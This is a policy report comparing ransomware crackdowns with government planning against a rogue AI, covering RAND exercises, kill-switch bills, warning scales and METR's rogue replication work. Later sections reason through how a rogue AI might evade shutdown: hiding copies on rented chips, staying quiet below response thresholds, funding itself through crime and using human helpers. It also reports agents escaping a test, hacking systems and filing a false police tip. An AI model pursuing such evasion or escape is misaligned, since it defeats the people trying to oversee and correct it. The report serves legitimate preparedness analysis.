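A gang that fears a crackdown could attack companies large enough to pay but too small to make the national news. After the Colonial attack, some gangs moved from the largest American targets to mid-sized ones to reduce scrutiny, the FBI reported in a February 2022 joint advisory from American, British and Australian cyber agencies. This is among the best evidence that pressure changed gangs' behaviour, because it describes whom they attacked and not just what they promised. But the British and Australian agencies were still seeing attacks on organisations of all sizes.

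The caution doesn't seem to have lasted. The median payment in FinCEN's data rose from about $124,000 in 2022 to $175,000 in 2023. The attacks on Change Healthcare and Ascension and the $75 million ransom followed in 2024. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage.

Since 2024 many gangs have again concentrated on smaller companies, this time apparently for different reasons. Cookson described newcomers who focus on small and mid-sized victims. Camichel saw the same shift in 2025 and attributed it to a belief that smaller victims pay faster. But The Record reported that the median payment rose more than fourfold that year as more gangs focused on larger victims. The median covers only victims who paid, however, so it could also have risen because more small companies refused to pay.

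Meurs expects many gangs to stay small to avoid notice while still attacking large companies that pay well. They can do this by stealing data without locking files, so the public sees no breakdown in services. Coveware reports that gangs increasingly work this way, mainly because it is quick and cheap, but expects some to return to more disruptive methods because so few victims now pay to keep stolen data private.

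Ransomware gangs seem more nervous about spending their money, but they kept attacking. Chainalysis found in 2024 that they were leaving more of their money in personal wallets than ever before, and thought they were afraid of police action against the services that launder it.

### Why a threshold might exist

Long before ransomware, economists had reasons to expect criminal businesses to stay small. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter found that mostly small, competing businesses ran illegal betting and loansharking in New York, rather than the Mafia monopolies many people had assumed.

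Reuter's explanation begins with the law. A criminal can't enforce a contract in court, the police can seize his assets, and any employee might inform on him, so he keeps his staff small and tells them little. He also struggles to borrow because he can't show a lender honest accounts, and he can't advertise for customers without attracting the police.

Ransomware gangs have found ways around much of this. Their software costs little to replace, their affiliates are contractors who don't need to know the operator's name, and a safe haven protects the leaders from arrest. But the gangs still have to recruit strangers. If each new affiliate has a 1% chance of being an informant, a gang with ten affiliates has about a 10% chance of having at least one, and a gang with LockBit's 194 has an 86% chance. The 1% is illustrative, but the FBI did get into ALPHV through an informant who answered the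 gang's advertisement.

This gives a gang a reason to stay small even if it never makes the news. But the risk rises steadily with each recruit and doesn't jump when the gang attacks a hospital or a pipeline, so Reuter's argument supports a gradual limit on size better than it supports a visibility threshold.

A threshold exists only if the government changes its behaviour when a gang crosses a line. Benjamin Lessing's *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017) examines this kind of policy by comparing crackdowns on traffickers in Colombia, Mexico and Brazil. Lessing argues that a trafficker gains little by holding back if the government hits every trafficker as hard as it can, but benefits from avoiding violence if the government saves its harshest measures for those who use it. In 2008, police in Rio de Janeiro began occupying poor neighbourhoods, announcing beforehand where they would go and concentrating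 on traffickers who fought back. Gun battles with the police fell for several years.

Lessing's argument depends on how much worse the punishment gets when a gang crosses the line. Suppose a gang expects to earn $20 million over the next few years. If attacking a hospital raises its chance of ruin from 10% to 60%, the attack costs it $10 million in expected income, so a $5 million ransom isn't worth it. If its chance of ruin is 60% either way, sparing the hospital doesn't make it any safer.

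The ransomware cases fit this fairly well. BlackMatter told affiliates to avoid pipelines after seeing what had happened to DarkSide. ALPHV dropped its ban on attacking hospitals after the FBI had seized its sites, when it had much less to lose. Qilin faced no special punishment after the Synnovis attack, and it kept growing.

But the comparison with drug traffickers fails in an important respect, because a trafficker generally knows when his men are shooting at the police, while a ransomware operator may not know that an affiliate's target is essential until the damage is done. Gangs therefore can't reliably avoid the targets that governments consider off limits, and governments have rarely enforced those limits consistently enough for gangs to learn what they are.

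Standing campaigns may further weaken gangs' incentive to avoid the most harmful attacks. The American programme announced in August 2026 lets companies pursue foreign gangs however little harm they have caused. One benefit could be to make ransomware less profitable for everyone. But unless the programme's directors save their harshest operations for the most harmful attacks, gangs may expect the same treatment for robbing a furniture maker as for shutting down a hospital, and would then have little reason to spare the hospital.

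## How governments have rehearsed and planned for a rogue AI

Police and prosecutors have had years of practice against ransomware gangs, but no one has much comparable experience with a rogue AI. Most of the published planning comes from think tanks and academics, although some officials have taken part in exercises. These plans describe a far larger response than anything governments did against REvil or LockBit, and much of that response depends on tools that nobody has built. No government appears to have put one agency in charge of responding to a rogue AI.

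### The RAND exercise

In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, began running a two-hour exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (programs that act on their own). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with different groups. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

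Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. RAND started the project itself and paid for it partly with donations, so the results show what informed people would try in a crisis, not what the US government has decided to do.

The participants first heard about a huge attack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide, were taking over factories, and hadn't communicated with anyone.

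All four groups spent part of the first half trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits conflicted. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly ask for that help while mobilising against China.

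Ransomware investigators rarely struggle to work out who attacked, because a gang that wants to be paid has to identify itself. Colonial Pipeline's staff found DarkSide's note on the first day. An AI that wanted nothing from its victims would not have this reason to reveal itself, so a government could act quickly and forcefully against the wrong culprit.

Participants identified some measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But every group doubted that the government could shut down a large number of machines or pick out the riskiest ones. Officials would need to know where the machines were and get help from their manufacturers, many of them foreign.

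Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted several things that would have to exist before the crisis:

- a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts
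- backup systems for services such as finance, food and healthcare
- a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI
- communications that the AI couldn't have compromised, which one group realised it might not have

Two groups also discussed the public's role and couldn't agree on it. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

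The exercise provides little evidence about whether there is a visibility threshold for AI. It opened with 26 deaths and disruption across the country, so the participants didn't have to decide whether it was an emergency. They might have reacted very differently to an AI that had stolen some money and hurt no one.

### Three options of last resort

Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's organisers, later wrote *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which considers three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes an extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe.

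The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power grids below. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions.

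Nobody can know how much equipment the pulses would destroy without setting them off, partly because buildings weaken them. The attack would also cripple the power and communications that people would need to survive and keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. The AI would still be on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and industry. Ireland's health service and UnitedHealth accepted much smaller disruptions when they disconnected their own systems to contain ransomware, and both took months to recover.

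The US government might not be able to shut down the internet, which was designed to survive the loss of any one part. Most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States. The internet also has more than 1,000 exchanges, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key cables would disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

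The easiest target may be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American, and the other three are in allied countries. But Vermeer doubts that losing it would stop a capable AI.

The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue's copies and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still highly speculative.

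The main difficulty with a hunter/killer AI is keeping control of it. If its makers restrain it tightly, it may lose to an unrestrained opponent, but if they give it enough freedom to win, it could become a second rogue AI. Its best advantage would be computing power, since a government could give it whole data centres.

Vermeer's bleak assessment covers only measures with worldwide reach. He deliberately left out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets. His paper is therefore a strong argument for acting early. Governments shut down REvil 15 weeks after the Kaseya attack, and a similar delay could be disastrous with an AI that was still spreading.

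### Matching the response to the damage

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out steps that a government could take before it reached Vermeer's last resorts. Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University who had reviewed Vermeer's paper, divides the measures into three classes:

- Class 0 covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre.
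- Class 1 covers shutting down groups of data centres, parts of networks or fleets of robots, with international help.
- Class 2 covers shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

He proposes that a measure becomes justified when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure would do. Suppose closing a region's data centres would cost $5 billion. Officials wouldn't close them over an AI that had done $500 million of damage, although they could still isolate the machines it was using.

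This threshold is based on harm rather than notoriety, and it is very high for the stronger measures. Taken literally, it would also require officials to wait for damage that an earlier shutdown could have prevented. The rule makes more sense if they count the damage they expect as well as the damage already done.

The right response also depends on whether the AI is resisting. Some losses of control could be accidents, in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to step in. For these accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Officials facing an AI that is working to defeat them would escalate one step at a time, with more senior approval for each step, and keep every measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

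Telling these cases apart could be as hard as attribution was for RAND's participants, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He also acknowledges that it doesn't properly address international coordination.

Containing the AI would only be the first stage. If officials reconnected the networks before removing it, they could undo the containment, but the longer they waited, the more harm the shutdown would do. Gruetzemacher therefore emphasizes resilience, which he thinks is politically easier than slowing AI development. One kind of resilience keeps it physically possible to regain control, for instance by ensuring people can always shut down power stations by hand. The other kind, such as secure supplies of food and medicine, makes drastic measures less harmful.

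He argues that resilience could also deter an AI considering a takeover. A government's threat to cut off the power isn't very credible if the country can't feed itself without electricity. But this assumes the AI would weigh the risk of retaliation much as Lessing's drug traffickers do, and the framework includes no evidence that it would.

### Deciding when to act

There is no agreed point at which a government would start using these measures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no shared definition of losing control of an AI. Governments rely mostly on AI developers to test and monitor their own models, with few independent checks.

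Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and criteria for detection. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources, and that developers write and rehearse escalation plans. Like Vermeer, they warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

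The most detailed proposal for thresholds comes from Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
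- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from its original behaviour over time

The warning level then depends on where these signs appear and how serious they are.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
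| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, with large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

The levels describe the evidence and don't commit any government to a particular response. They also rely on a distinction between testing and real use that soon proved hard to apply. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and code. The incident began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it compromised another company's systems, and measurable harm belongs to Level 4.

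The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the scale, had also run two tabletop exercises. It found that policymakers knew much less than researchers about what a loss of control could involve, and the scale won't help much if they don't understand its warnings.

### Who would be in charge?

The government's reaction to the OpenAI incident was mild. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and was monitoring the situation, and members of Congress proposed new laws. Hugging Face reported the hack to law enforcement, but two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. After the Colonial attack, by contrast, the government convened nine departments and agencies within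 days, though the public had much more reason to notice a fuel shortage.

CNN found little consensus in the White House about who was responsible for overseeing AI. "It's somewhat of a mess right now," an expert close to the discussions said. The programme that the president ordered in August 2026 targets foreign criminal groups, so it doesn't obviously cover a rogue AI, which might have no group behind it.

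The US government had already shown that it could take an advanced model offline. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, another leading AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the block was temporary.

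The Commerce Department intervened quickly and forcefully, but it used export control law and had no agreed standard for when to intervene this way. The intervention also worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed, while the developer of a rogue AI couldn't obey because it would have lost control of the model.

The bill that comes closest to naming a responsible agency is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any of four events could trigger an order:

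- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would have to comply even while it appealed, and could be fined up to $20 million a day if it refused. The financial threshold is low compared with the cost of the Change Healthcare attack.

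However, the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The OpenAI agent escaped from a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the power would have applied. The bill also covers only large companies and very expensive models. Even a company it covers can't switch off copies running on computers the company doesn't control.

The draft was dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident made the proposal more urgent but didn't prompt it. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, told DW that the government needed "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. In August he said the bill had to pass that year because AI agents were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have become law by early December. In October, Klaassen and Frazier still considered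 it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026).

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would allow regulations giving a minister last-resort powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a page by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The bill was still in committee there in late August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).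 Even if the power becomes law, a minister would need someone to find the AI and work out which data centres it was using.

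## Whether the ransomware pattern would hold for a rogue AI

Several notorious ransomware gangs closed mainly because their members feared what governments might do next. A rogue AI would probably be easier than a gang to cut off from money and computers, but harder to frighten and possibly much harder to find. Governments might therefore be able to keep it small, but only if they noticed it early.

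### The case for a ceiling

A capable AI system needs expensive computers to run on. A large openly available model takes up about 150 to 800 gigabytes, at least 40,000 times as much as WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017. WannaCry could run on an ordinary office PC, but a large model needs several specialised chips, and their owner would probably notice if someone else used them all night.

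The AI would have to rent, buy or steal those chips, and renting or buying takes money. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, thought that honest online work such as freelance programming could pay for an AI to keep running, but probably not for it to train new models. Cybercrime could bring in much more, but it would also attract police and security researchers. Rohlf doubted that any of this would happen soon, partly because models then lacked the hacking skills. Models have since gained many of those skills, but his point about money still stands. An AI could keep running without drawing attention, but it would probably have to steal from people to make much more money, and its victims would complain.

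Governments would also have more reason to work together than they do against ransomware. Russia tolerates gangs that leave Russian companies alone, and it can arrest them if they don't. It could not use the threat of arrest to restrain a rogue AI. In RAND's exercise, participants wanted China's help once they learned that an AI was responsible.

Governments also wouldn't need to extradite a rogue AI. Hackers in Russia can start again after police seize their servers because they still have their skills, but a rogue AI's skills are stored on its computers, so seizing every copy would stop it. The original developer would probably still have the model and could help officials work out how it behaves.

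One view is that ransomware is a harder problem than a rogue AI would be. Police suppressed LockBit for about a year and a half even though its leader was safe in Russia, so they might do even better against a rogue AI that no government wanted to protect.

The argument's weakest assumption is that growth causes harm people notice. Qilin became the largest ransomware gang in the world by robbing thousands of companies, most of them too small to make national news. An AI could steal less from each of even more victims.

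### Rogue replication

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a gloomier view in 2024. It used the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that could get and keep the resources they need to run without humans, and evade shutdown. METR argued that such systems could find ways to make money, and that the authorities would have trouble finding computers that an AI had carefully hidden. But the researchers disagreed about whether a population of these systems would grow large.

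Hiding the computers seems feasible. Nobody keeps track of most of the world's powerful chips, and some companies rent them out while asking few questions. In a forum debate about self-replicating agents, one participant said they had just rented three servers, each with eight high-end chips, without any identity check. Another imagined an AI operating as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each handling its own security, and thought that even a concerted international effort might fail to shut them all down.

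But the same participant argued that governments could certainly limit the scale of such an operation. The world could keep rogue systems out of most of the chip supply, and their position would get worse as manufacturers took more care over who bought newer chips. The participant would be surprised if rogue systems could compete with legitimate companies that had far more computing power. Another participant pointed out that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect.

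This seems the most plausible position in the debate, and it resembles what has happened with ransomware. Police haven't got rid of the gangs, but no single gang now dominates the trade as LockBit did. A surviving AI might be more dangerous than a surviving gang, though, because it could improve if it got better software. The participant who thought rogue AIs would be hard to eliminate didn't expect them to threaten a takeover without much greater abilities or resources.

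METR has revisited the question several times. In late 2025 it assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that models developed over the next six months were very unlikely to be capable of rogue replication if progress stayed on trend. An AI evading police and fraud investigators would have to carry out complex operations reliably, and METR had found that models did worse in messy real situations than in tests. The forecast period ended around April 2026, and models have improved a great deal since, so the forecast is now mainly of historical interest.

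METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a finding from May that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make it robust against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. Police would have a harder job shutting down an AI running on rented servers in ten countries, because they have far less control over those servers than a company has over its own machines.

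### Fear, money and partners

Government pressure on DarkSide and REvil seems to have worked in large part because the groups were afraid. Rohlf doubted that fear would work on an AI, writing that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

The threat of deletion would more likely make a rogue AI hide than give up, since an AI pursuing some goal couldn't achieve it after being deleted. DarkSide's operators could take their affiliates' money and disappear, and ALPHV's may have retired on the Change Healthcare ransom. A rogue AI would have no comparable way to retire, so governments couldn't count on it to quit, as several gangs did.

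Any people who worked for the AI could still fear arrest. The AI might need someone to pass an identity check, collect chips from a shop or plug them in. Police could arrest these helpers or turn them into informants, even if the helpers didn't know they were working for an AI.

Seizures should hurt an AI more than a gang. The affiliate who lost most of Colonial's ransom to the FBI could presumably still afford a laptop and keep hacking, whereas an AI that lost its savings might be unable to pay for next month's computing. But an AI would have less need to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, a step that exposes criminals to scrutiny from exchanges and the police, because some sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency directly.

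How much a seizure achieves also depends on what the AI is running on. If it works through stolen accounts at an AI company, the company can stop it by closing them. Criminals already trade in such accounts, so this would be an easy way to start. An AI that had copied its own model onto rented servers would be much harder to stop, because no single company could shut it down.

A rogue AI might also need fewer partners, because copies of itself could do the work of a gang's affiliates. The copies wouldn't need a share of the money, and an FBI informant couldn't join them by answering an advertisement. But if police captured one copy, they could run it thousands of times in a laboratory to learn how the others were likely to behave, which they can't do with an informant from a human gang.

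Reputation would also matter less to a rogue AI than to a ransomware gang. If it lived on ransoms, it would need victims to trust that its decryption keys would work, but it could instead run scams or steal cryptocurrency, which doesn't require the victim's trust.

### Safe havens, recovery and patience

Most governments would have little interest in sheltering an AI they couldn't control, but they might shelter one without meaning to. In Myanmar, local militias protect scam centres in return for money, and a corrupt official elsewhere might rent out a building full of chips without asking who was paying. The AI could also pose as an ordinary criminal gang and get the tolerance Russia gives such gangs.

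A hostile government might decide that the AI was useful, or refuse to believe what Washington said about it. International cooperation would be strongest once everyone agreed that the culprit was an AI, and RAND's participants had trouble agreeing on that. Governments might therefore gain this advantage over ransomware cases only after the slowest part of the response, which is identifying the culprit.

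After a seizure, a gang's members rebuild it, sometimes within days. An AI could rebuild from one hidden copy, which would have all the skills of the original. It would still need chips and money, so it would restart small. It could also expose itself by going back to a server that police were watching, much as REvil did when it restored from its backups.

The hardest point to judge is whether a rogue AI would be more patient than a ransomware gang. A gang's members want to spend their money, and affiliates leave if the work runs out. An AI could leave a copy of itself in storage for a year at almost no cost. But that copy wouldn't be earning money or learning anything, and AI companies now release better models every few months, which defenders can use. An AI that hid for a year might face much stronger opponents, so it would have reasons both to hide and to act quickly.

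### What a slow response could cost

A delay that hardly matters against a gang could matter a great deal against an AI that copies itself. If an operation doubles in size every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. The table shows this growth over two response delays from 2021, the 31 days from the Colonial attack to the bitcoin seizure and the 107 days from the Kaseya attack to REvil's collapse.

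| Response lag | Growth if it doubles every 60 days | Growth if it doubles every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 1.4-fold | About 9-fold |
| 107 days | 3.4-fold | About 1,700-fold |

Both doubling times are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A response about as slow as the one to REvil would be fast enough only if the slower doubling time is right.

However, the table leaves out the cost of this growth. Suppose the AI starts with 100 rented chips at $2 an hour each. If it doubles that number every 60 days, after 107 days it has about 340 chips and pays about $6 million a year in rent, which a successful gang could afford. If it doubles every 10 days, it has about 166,000 chips by then and owes $8 million a day. Ransomware victims worldwide paid less than a third of that much per day in 2025, and the AI's rent would exceed their total payments from about day 89.

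An AI therefore couldn't keep doubling every 10 days on ransoms alone. It would have to find much more money or steal an enormous amount of computing, and somebody would probably notice either. This supports the idea of a ceiling, but one that might be too high to be reassuring. After 31 days the fast-growing AI would be renting about 860 chips for $15 million a year, which it might be able to pay without anyone noticing.

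The table also assumes that governments notice the AI on the first day. The ransomware lags start when an attack came to light, but an AI could have been growing for months before anyone noticed it. It would become easier to spot as it grew, so later delays might be shorter. More copies don't always make an AI more powerful, since a thousand copies of a mediocre hacker could all fail against the same well-defended bank.

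Whether the response works also depends on how fast the AI copies itself. If police remove 90% of its copies, an AI that doubles every 60 days needs about 200 days to return to its former size, while one that doubles every 10 days needs only 33.

Repeated seizures could still limit its growth. To stop that growth entirely, police would have to remove about 30% of the slower operation's computers every 31 days, or about 88% of the faster one's. Limiting a rogue AI without eliminating it therefore looks realistic if it grows slowly, but nothing in the ransomware cases suggests that police could keep up the seizures needed to contain a fast-growing one.

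### Would it stay quiet until it was too strong?

If governments mainly respond to notorious attacks, a rogue AI could learn to avoid such attacks. It might leave hospitals and pipelines alone and do nothing alarming until nobody could stop it. Keeping the threshold for a government response secret wouldn't be practical, because news reports and court papers describe what happened to DarkSide and REvil, and AI companies train their models on text of that kind.

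This sort of restraint is useful with ransomware, and Lessing's argument about drug traffickers supports encouraging it. But a rogue AI might hold back only temporarily and use the time to grow.

Ransomware gangs have often failed to stay below the threshold that triggers government escalation, but an AI might do better. It could research each target first, and its copies might be more willing than hired hackers to leave a rich victim alone.

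A criminal group that stays quiet can operate for a long time. Gootloader's owners sold access to ransomware gangs for eight years before police disrupted the malware. But the known American victims of attacks that used it lost only about $3.6 million a year. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 200 chips year-round. An AI that earned as much as Qilin, roughly $35 million a year, could rent about 2,000.

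A couple of thousand chips could support a lot of hacking, but a leading AI company uses vastly more. An AI funded by inconspicuous crime would therefore struggle to become stronger than the companies and governments looking for it. This estimate could be badly wrong if the AI stole most of its computing, found a way to improve itself with much less computing, or got help from a government. Still, waiting until it was unstoppable would work only if it had the resources to become that strong.

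The worry is more serious if officials act only after damage. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, which matches the response to the damage, an AI that had done almost no harm would face little more than monitoring and the isolation of a few systems. Officials could give the AI less reason to wait by also acting on less obvious signs, such as forged identities, stolen computing accounts or chips with no plausible owner. Acquiring resources without permission is already a sign of danger on the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

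There's little evidence so far of an AI pursuing such a long-term strategy. Anthropic reviewed incidents from 2026 in which Claude, its AI model, took hostile actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In every incident a single copy of Claude acted alone and never tried to conceal evidence. It kept trying to solve the exercise, though in some cases it tried to stop. This is mildly reassuring, but an AI that had concealed its actions well wouldn't have shown up in the review.

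### AI-run attacks in 2026

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed the first documented ransomware operation in which an AI agent carried out the entire attack. According to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, the agent got in through a flaw that the software's makers had fixed more than a year earlier. It wrote over 600 pieces of attack code during the attack, moved to a second server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note.

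The agent also botched the extortion. It displayed the decryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the files by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note was a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation. Sysdig thought the AI might have reproduced it from its training data, although the attacker could also have chosen it deliberately.

About three weeks after the first break-in, the attackers returned to the same victim with new ransomware designed to lock up AI models and their training data. They had also fixed the problem with the key. The security company Sysdig had already made the first attack public, but that evidently didn't deter them.

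The agent wasn't a rogue AI, because a human chose the victim and set up the servers, so police still had somebody to arrest. But the agent did the work of an affiliate, and a gang that used agents instead of affiliates would recruit fewer strangers who might inform on it. AI could therefore weaken the limits on human gangs before any AI goes rogue.

ZeroFox expects the next publicly identified attack of this kind to come from an obscure group. Established gangs such as Qilin and Akira have more to lose from a tool that permanently ruins files. ZeroFox thinks they will develop agents privately until the tools are reliable. If so, criminals can already do more than the public cases show. A capable rogue AI would have at least as much reason to hide its methods.

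AI-assisted attacks also became much more common that autumn. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the summer's warnings. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses, but warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and persistence of attacks and lowering their cost.

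The British agency described people using AI tools, not AI systems acting for themselves. But the surge could make a rogue AI harder to recognise, because its break-ins would look like other attackers'. Investigators who found signs of an AI agent would reasonably assume that a criminal was running it. The surge should also push companies to fix old flaws and watch for automated attacks, which would help defend against a rogue AI. It isn't clear yet whether those better defences would outweigh the difficulty of recognising one.

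A much smaller incident that summer showed that the authorities can easily miss an AI's unintended actions. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

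Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Claude had sent it 81 days earlier, and it had been in the website's records all along. In 81 days, an operation that doubled every 60 days would grow about 2.5-fold, and one doubling every 10 days would grow about 270-fold.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a single false tip does far less damage than a spreading AI and gives investigators much less to find. But the police learned about it only because the developer told them. A rogue AI would be outside its developer's control, and its developer might not know what it was doing either.
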